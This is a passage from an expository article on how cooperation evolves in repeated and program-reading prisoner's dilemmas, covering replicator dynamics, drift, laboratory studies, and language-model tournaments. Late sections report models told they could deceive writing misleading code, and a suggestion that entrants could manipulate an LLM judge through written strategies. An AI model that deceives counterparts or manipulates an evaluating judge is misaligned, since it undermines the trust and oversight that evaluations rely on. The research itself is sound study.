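dx/dt = x(1 − x)(197x − 1).

The look-ahead program takes over if it starts with more than 1/197 of the population, or about 0.5%, and dies out if it starts with less. The starting shares that lead to cooperation are called the basin of attraction of cooperation, and here they make up about 99.5% of the possible range. For tit-for-tat at δ = 2/3, they make up only two-thirds.

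A large basin does not explain how cooperation could start in a population where everyone defects. A single look-ahead program has no copy to meet, so it scores 99 in every match and falls behind the defectors. The difficulty is getting a second copy, since two are enough to outscore the defectors in any population of fewer than 194 if each program plays every other once.

### Why equilibrium is not evolutionary stability

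Biologists use a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy r, one of two conditions holds:

- s scores more against s than r does.
- They score the same against s, but s scores more against r than r does against itself.

The second condition applies when a newcomer r does as well against the existing population as s does. Neutral stability weakens this condition, requiring only that s score at least as much against r as r does against itself. No single newcomer can gain an advantage over a neutrally stable strategy, but one can sometimes become more common by chance.

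The look-ahead program is neutrally stable. If another program scores 300 against it, the look-ahead program also scores 300, and two copies of the other program cannot average more than that, because mutual cooperation gives the highest combined score. But the look-ahead program isn't evolutionarily stable, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both score 300 against it, against each other and against their own copies.

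When programs can simulate each other, always-defect fails even the weaker test. The version of the look-ahead program with an extra round-1 check loses nothing against always-defect, so it has an advantage at any positive share of the population. Without simulation, no deterministic strategy could both lose nothing against always-defect and cooperate with itself. To lose nothing, it would have to defect in every round against always-defect. Two copies of it would then both defect in round 1, which produces the same history as a match against always-defect, so they would keep defecting.

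The advantage depends on simulation being free. If the check in round 1 lowers the program's payoff by c points and the other checks are free, the program needs a share above c/200, which is 0.05% when c is 0.1. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) shows a similar but general barrier in repeated games with discounting, which here means an uncertain length. If complexity lowers payoffs slightly, always-defect has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share that any newcomer must exceed before it can spread.

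### Drift and the last-round defector

In a finite population, shares also change by chance (drift). Suppose one tit-for-tat program appears among N − 1 look-ahead programs. Since all score 300, the expected number of tit-for-tat programs stays at one. The chance that tit-for-tat reaches a share y before dying out is therefore about 1/(yN).

Drift matters because it can allow a third program to invade. Suppose tit-for-tat has drifted to a share y of the population, and a program appears that plays tit-for-tat but defects in round 100. It scores 302 against tit-for-tat and 293 against the look-ahead program, for an average of 293 + 9y. It outscores the existing programs once y is above 7/9, or about 78%. In a population of 1,000, tit-for-tat has about a 1 in 778 chance of reaching that share by drift if it starts as a single program.

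A smaller share of unconditional cooperators is enough to let always-defect in. Always-defect scores 500 against them and 104 against the look-ahead program, so it can enter once they make up 49.5% of the population. But the version of the look-ahead program that tests for retaliation exploits unconditional cooperators whatever their share, and still cooperates with the look-ahead program and tit-for-tat. If this version is present, selection removes unconditional cooperators before they become common, but it doesn't remove tit-for-tat, which retaliates and so passes the test.

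The look-ahead program can recover if a few copies survive. The table below shows how it would do in a population where nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat but defects in the last k rounds.

| Final rounds of defection (k) | Late defector against its copy | Look-ahead against late defector | Late defector against look-ahead | Share the look-ahead program needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 | 298 | 293 | Any |
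| 2 | 296 | 298 | 293 | Any |
| 3 | 294 | 294 | 294 | Any |
| 4 | 292 | 291 | 296 | Over 1/5 |
| 10 | 280 | 279 | 284 | Over 1/17 |
| 50 | 200 | 199 | 204 | Over 1/97 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 104 | Over 1/197 |

A last-round defector therefore cannot keep its gains against the look-ahead program. It spreads by exploiting tit-for-tat and loses its advantage as tit-for-tat disappears. Tit-for-tat cannot recover this way, because it scores less than the last-round defector against both tit-for-tat (300 to 302) and the last-round defector (297 to 298). The look-ahead program is in its worst position when the rest of the population defects from round 97 on. These defectors exploit it once before the check, and it must make up a fifth of the population to offset the loss.

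Without simulation, populations don't always settle into constant defection, even though the chain of ever-earlier defections should end there. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, added mutation to replicator dynamics and studied two sets of strategies for matches of known length. The first set always has a stable state corresponding to the equilibrium of constant defection if mutations are rare enough. In the second set, the stable states disappear for some combinations of payoffs, match length and mutation rate, and the population cycles between mixtures of strategies.

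### No strategy is safe from indirect invasion

In an indirect invasion, a neutral program drifts into a population at equilibrium and gives a second newcomer an advantage. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without random moves can be evolutionarily stable, which cast doubt on some of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, went further and proved that every equilibrium in the repeated game of uncertain length can be indirectly invaded if the continuation probability is high enough.

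A population of always-defect can also be displaced. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes one way this can happen, starting with suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. This strategy always defects against always-defect and against itself, so it can spread by drift. Once it has spread, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays tit-for-tat can invade, because its second cooperative move gets suspicious tit-for-tat to keep cooperating.

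In long matches, cooperation can enter a population of defectors much more easily than always-defect can enter a population of tit-for-tat players. At δ = 0.99 with the standard payoffs, suspicious tit-for-tat only has to drift to about 1% of the population before the more generous strategy gains. For always-defect to enter a tit-for-tat population, unconditional cooperators have to drift to 49.5%. In a population of 1,000, a single neutral newcomer has about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the first threshold and a 1 in 495 chance of reaching the second. These figures cover only one path in each direction, and other mutants may offer shorter ones.

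The 2018 paper also tests the theory with simulations. Strategies were finite automata with no limit on the number of states, and a mutation could add or delete a state, or change a move or a transition. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the population started with everyone defecting and then moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the moves away from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

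The theorem covers strategies that respond to past moves, so it doesn't directly apply to programs that simulate each other in a match of known length. But the tit-for-tat path shows that the look-ahead program has the same weakness. When everyone cooperates, the check in round 98 finds nothing and doesn't change the program's score, so selection cannot favour programs that run the check over those that don't.

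This changes if players always have some chance of making the wrong move. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a deterministic strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, but only if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. The look-ahead program fails this condition, since defecting in round 100 after 99 cooperative rounds would still gain 2 points. But occasional mistakes would help it resist drift. If tit-for-tat defects by accident against the look-ahead program, it cooperates in the next round while the look-ahead program defects, so it scores one point less than a copy of the look-ahead program would. An unconditional cooperator that makes the same mistake loses a point in every remaining round. However, two look-ahead programs also stop cooperating after one mistake, which happens in about 18% of matches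 if each move has a 0.1% chance of error.

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (2015)* points out that tit-for-tat has to use energy to interpret the opponent's last move, much as some programs lose points by simulating. Unconditional cooperators can therefore replace tit-for-tat even without drift.

### Populations of programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues also tested whether selection favours cooperation in the single-round dilemma whose equilibria they enumerated. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Four of the eight programs cooperate with copies of themselves.

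| Program | Rule | Move against its copy |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | Cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect | Defect |
| TitForTatBot | Make the move that the opponent makes against CooperateBot | Cooperate |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | Defect |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Defect |
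| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or a program that mirrors it | Cooperate |
| DupocBot | Cooperate if a proof exists, within a length limit, that the opponent will cooperate | Cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defect if a proof exists, within a length limit, that the opponent will defect | Defect |

Under the replicator equation, all 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations evolved to full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs and was the only survivor in eight.

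These final mixtures contain the same kind of ties as a population of look-ahead programs and tit-for-tat. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all score 2 against one another, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others. DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs can score more against DupocBot than DupocBot scores against itself. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, DupocBot makes up at least 1/9 of the population. The replicator equation doesn't include random drift, so the experiment could not measure how often DupocBot's share would fall below 1/9 in a finite population.

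The result held up fairly well when the researchers changed the set of programs. When they removed CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation. When they instead added two programs that each defect against only one opponent, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of these programs, DupocTrollBot, defects against DupocBot but cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the share back to 100%.

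The outcomes of two of the original pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. The main results assume that DupocBot fails to find a proof of cooperation in these cases. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the runs ended.

Those 41 populations may not have settled at defection. DupocBot loses nothing against DefectBot and gains 2 points against its own copy, so it has an advantage at any share in a population of just these two. But when it is rare, it hardly ever meets a copy, so its share x grows at a rate of only about 2x². Starting from one in a billion, it would take about half a billion units of time to become common. The look-ahead program with a check in round 1 would face the same delay.

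Random starting populations may also make cooperation look easier to establish than it is, because on average they give each of the eight programs an eighth of the population, far more than a newcomer would have. The choice of programs also matters. García and Traulsen show that a model with only unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and always-defect overestimates cooperation compared with one that includes every deterministic response to the opponent's last move. Two of the three strategies in the smaller model are cooperative, so random mutation alone favours cooperation.

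### How much a program needs to know

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program, instead of its opponent's code, the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (the opponent identified exactly). A program cooperated only if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reached a threshold, called caution, which the researchers also varied.

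The information was either behavioural, which made it hard to distinguish programs that act alike, or syntactic, which made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
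| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selection changed abruptly at these thresholds. With behavioural information and caution of 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations defected except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, where they cycled among four programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The single thresholds depend on the same assumption about proofs as before. Under the alternative assumption, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where there are none.

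A theorem in the same paper helps explain why some transparency is necessary. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player prefers. The opponent then cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To support cooperation, the information must reveal a change from cooperation to defection, which is why the look-ahead program has to run its opponent in the final rounds.

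Other kinds of transparency can make cooperation less stable. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* studies repeated games in which a player sometimes sees the other's current move before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations became much less stable once the chance of seeing the move reached 0.4, because strategies were predictable enough for a best reply to replace them. A player who sees that the other has already cooperated can defect without changing that move, whereas switching to a program that defects against DupocBot makes DupocBot defect too.

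## Experiments with people and with language models

The proof for the look-ahead program assumes that both players know how long the match will last, that each commits to a program before the match starts, and that each program can run the other. Researchers have tested people and language models (AI systems that produce text) in settings that share some of these features.

| Players | Length | What they learn about the opponent | Strategy fixed in advance |
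|---|---|---|---|
| People in laboratories | Known or uncertain | Past moves | No |
| Language models choosing each move | Uncertain, at most 30 rounds | Past moves | No |
| Language models writing programs | 10 rounds, known | Source code | Yes |
| Written strategies applied by a judge | One decision in each role | Full text | Yes |

### Known and uncertain length in the laboratory

People in these experiments saw only past moves and could not simulate one another, so only the proofs without simulation apply to them.

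In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) paid 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play prisoner's dilemmas on computers. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the match continued, with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew that a match would last one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths those probabilities produce. No two students played each other in more than one match. The table leaves out the first three matches under each rule, when most of the learning took place.

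| Average rounds | Cooperation in round 1, uncertain length | Cooperation in round 1, known length | Cooperation in last round, known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 10.6% |

The difference appears in round 1, when both groups can expect the same number of rounds, so length alone doesn't explain it. In a separate test, 93% of subjects gave estimates at or below the correct figure, which suggests that students facing the die didn't expect longer matches than the odds implied.

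Dal Bó also checked whether behaviour followed the equilibrium threshold, using two sets of payoffs. With T, R, P and S equal to 100, 65, 35 and 10, grim trigger is an equilibrium against itself only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. With 100, 75, 45 and 10, the threshold is 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second.

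Always-defect remained common even where cooperation was an equilibrium. At a continuation probability of 3/4, 39% of individual actions fitted always-defect and 36% fitted grim trigger. When the game had a known length of four rounds, 50% fitted always-defect and 21% fitted grim trigger. These percentages don't measure how many students used each strategy, since several strategies produce the same moves against a cooperator.

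*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports mixed results from later comparisons. In a game about trust, experienced players trusted each other more when the length was uncertain. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, uncertain length did not raise contributions, although they fell less between the first round and the last. A third study found no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but each subject played only one match and had no chance to learn.

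### When people cooperate under uncertain length

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 34% of subjects cooperated in round 1 of their first match and 14% in round 1 of their seventh. Where it could, the rates were 51% and 49%. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each subject played between 23 and 77 matches, and cooperation also fell to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium.

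About half of fairly experienced players still defected at the start of matches in which cooperation was an equilibrium. One reason is that the equilibrium condition assumes the opponent will cooperate. A player who isn't sure of this has to consider the loss from cooperating with a defector. That loss depends on S, which does not appear in grim trigger's threshold.

Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore looked at a stricter condition, risk dominance, which here means that grim trigger does at least as well as always-defect against an opponent equally likely to play either. With the standard payoffs, this requires a continuation probability of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for equilibrium. In the seventh match, 56% of subjects cooperated in round 1 where the condition held and 16% where it did not.

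Even risk dominance didn't guarantee much cooperation. How far a game exceeded the requirement predicted cooperation better, as measured by the critical share of grim trigger players above which grim trigger does better than always-defect. In most laboratory games this share is far higher than the 1/197 for the standard payoffs at a continuation probability of 0.99.

### How defection moves to earlier rounds

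If people learn to reason backwards from a known last round, their first defection should come earlier with practice. Experiments had produced conflicting results. In one experiment with ten-round matches, the first defection came later with practice, moving from an average of round 1.5 in the first match to round 5.5 in the last, as if people were learning to cooperate.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University, in which most subjects played 30 matches. The new experiment had an "easy" and a "difficult" game. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39 in both games. T was 63 and S was 22 in the easy game, while T was 87 and S was 5 in the difficult one.

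| Game | Rounds | Critical share for grim trigger | Cooperation in round 1, matches 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, matches 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Longer matches seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. The two middle rows test another common explanation, that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. These two treatments have equal critical shares, but one has four rounds and the other eight. If the difficulty of reasoning back were the main cause, eight rounds should have produced clearly more cooperation, but the rates of cooperation in round 1 did not differ significantly.

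The conflicting results came from two kinds of learning. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settled on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, which is grim trigger with a planned switch to defection in some later round. The share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 60% in the first match to 85% in the last. This made early defections rarer, so the average first defection came later, even though players who had established cooperation were ending it sooner. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for a first defection, leaving aside round 1, moved one round earlier for every ten matches.

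Players defect earlier and earlier, as in the proof for games of known length, but the change is slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated up to 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80% even after long experience, but by the last match cooperation had dropped to about 20% in round 4 and 1% in round 8. In the other three treatments, cooperation quickly fell below 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, their cooperation also fell below 10%, in fewer than 50 matches.

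A look-ahead program would stop this process in both eight-round games. In the easy game, it would check the last two rounds from round 6, since a defector gains only 12 points from defecting and loses 24 over two rounds of retaliation. In the difficult game, a defector gains 36 points and loses 12 in each round of retaliation, so the program would have to check the last four rounds from round 4. In the difficult four-round game, only three rounds follow the first, so an opponent could defect immediately and still get 204 points, the same as for full cooperation.

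### Language models choosing their own moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments with the standard payoffs in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, and every player met every other in each of five phases. High scorers then gained copies and low scorers lost them. The models, all now several generations old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google and, in the final tournament, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic.

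After each round, a match continued with a probability of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, and the models were given this probability. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat can each be an equilibrium against itself at 0.9 and 0.75, but not at 0.25. Matches were limited to 30 rounds. A player who knew about this limit would have a reason to defect in round 30, but fewer than 5% of matches reached it even at a continuation probability of 0.9.

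The models almost never died out. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, retaliated against defectors, and adapted best to changing conditions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, and did very badly in hostile populations as a result. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated nearly all its rivals, including OpenAI's model. Claude was the most likely to return to cooperation after a defection, but still did better than OpenAI's model when the two were compared directly.

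The models also wrote a short explanation for each of nearly 32,000 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models took both the likely length of the match and the opponent's strategy into account, but this did not always lead to a good move. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected in round 4 because the opponent had defected twice and seemed likely to do so again. The opponent was playing tit-for-tat with a 10% chance of overlooking a defection, so its two defections must have been responses to Gemini's defections in the first two rounds. If Gemini also defected in round 3, returning to cooperation in round 4 would have earned it about 9.3 points on average over the rest of the match, compared with about 5.6 for constant defection. Gemini didn't know the opponent's rule, but it seems to have mistaken the opponent's retaliation for hostility.

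These tournaments provide little evidence about always-defect, which was not one of the ten classic strategies. They also don't test for equilibrium. Copies of the same model played each other, but a model that picks its words partly at random can play differently each time, and the researchers did not search for the best reply to any model.

### Language models reading and writing programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous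 strategies by name. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

The question is easier than the one a cooperative program has to answer, because a correct prediction doesn't reveal whether a program retaliates. Simulating a deterministic program would answer the question with certainty.

Even so, 88% accuracy would be enough to deter a late defector. Suppose the look-ahead program used predictions instead of simulation in round 98, and misjudged 12% of cooperators and 12% of defectors. Over the last three rounds, an opponent set to defect in round 100 would average 0.12 × 11 + 0.88 × 2 = 3.08 points. One set to cooperate, but to retaliate if wrongly punished, would average 0.88 × 9 + 0.12 × 2 = 8.16. But the program would no longer be an exact equilibrium against itself. A copy would sometimes defect by mistake and would average only 7.96, so a designer could gain 0.2 points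 by removing the prediction check from that copy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each program played a ten-round match and received the opponent's current source code as an input. After each match, the models received the result and their opponent's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some models to maximize their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and told others that they could deceive their opponents.

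Programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the repeated dilemma, they became simpler and increasingly resembled tit-for-tat, which left them open to the usual defection in the last round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes as approximate equilibria. The models could punish a late defection by rewriting their programs for the next match, but the last match was known in advance.

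The researchers used the average scores in a replicator equation to see which instructions would survive. In the repeated dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction, depending on the initial mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain instruction to maximize the score always took over. These results apply to instructions rather than individual programs, because models given the same instruction wrote many different programs. None of the three instructions is equivalent to always defecting.

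Models with the deceptive instruction tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the main source of code meant to mislead, but did not substantially outscore them.

### Written strategies and a judge

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. Here the dictator either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and judged what the dictator's document required. Every strategy played against every other in both roles, and also against itself.

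A pair's total scores over the two roles form a prisoner's dilemma, though not a repeated one, because there are no later rounds in which to retaliate. Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so extra units are worth less to a player who already has many. A player's total is 7.55 for taking while the other shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take, and 3.43 for sharing while the other takes.

The last column shows whether any of the nine strategies scores more against a given strategy than a copy of that strategy does. This can be checked because Glass published every decision.

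| Strategy | When it shares | Total score | Equilibrium against itself among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 | Yes |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative, but not unconditionally | 59.01 | Yes |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 | Yes |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 56.30 | No |
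| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 | No |
| Universalizability | The recipient's copies would share with each other | 55.62 | No |
| Intelligence | The recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | 52.86 | No |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 | No |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 | Yes |

Eight of the nine strategies share with their own copies, but only three of those eight are Nash equilibria against themselves. The conditional cooperator, for example, is not an equilibrium, because Chivalry scores 7.55 against it and a copy of itself would score 6.87. The conditional cooperator shares with Chivalry, but Chivalry takes from it because the conditional cooperator would take from Generous.

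Selfish, the counterpart of always-defect, came last because only Generous shared with it. It is still an equilibrium against itself, since no strategy can do better than 4.11 against it. Glass considers this a reason to distrust Nash equilibrium here. Cooperation coalition does at least as well as Selfish against each of the nine strategies and better against some, so an author who thought that any of the nine might appear would never choose Selfish. Glass acknowledges that this argument depends on the list of possible opponents.

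Glass also modelled a population in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting points led to equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and the conditional cooperator. The rest led to a mixture in which Chivalry protected Generous. Selfish took over only when Glass reduced the value of half the sum to less than half the value of the whole. Players then score higher when both take than when both share, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

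When two copies of Mirror play each other, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. ε-grounded FairBot uses chance to settle such cases, but in Glass's game the judge settles them, and here it chose sharing. In a similar case, the judge's explanation was that reciprocal strategies are cooperative by nature. If the judge chose taking instead, the two copies would get 4.11 each, so Mirror's success depends partly on the judge.

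Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But the nine documents are short and honest, and one written to mislead the judge could be a harder test. A reader of an earlier announcement, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, predicted that entrants would do best by writing text to manipulate the judge, and suggested using programs that could read or run each other instead. Someone replied that a person reviews the entries and rejects clear attempts at manipulation, and that programs complex enough to analyse others would themselves be too complex to analyse. The point about complexity applies less to the look-ahead program, which runs its opponent instead of analysing it.
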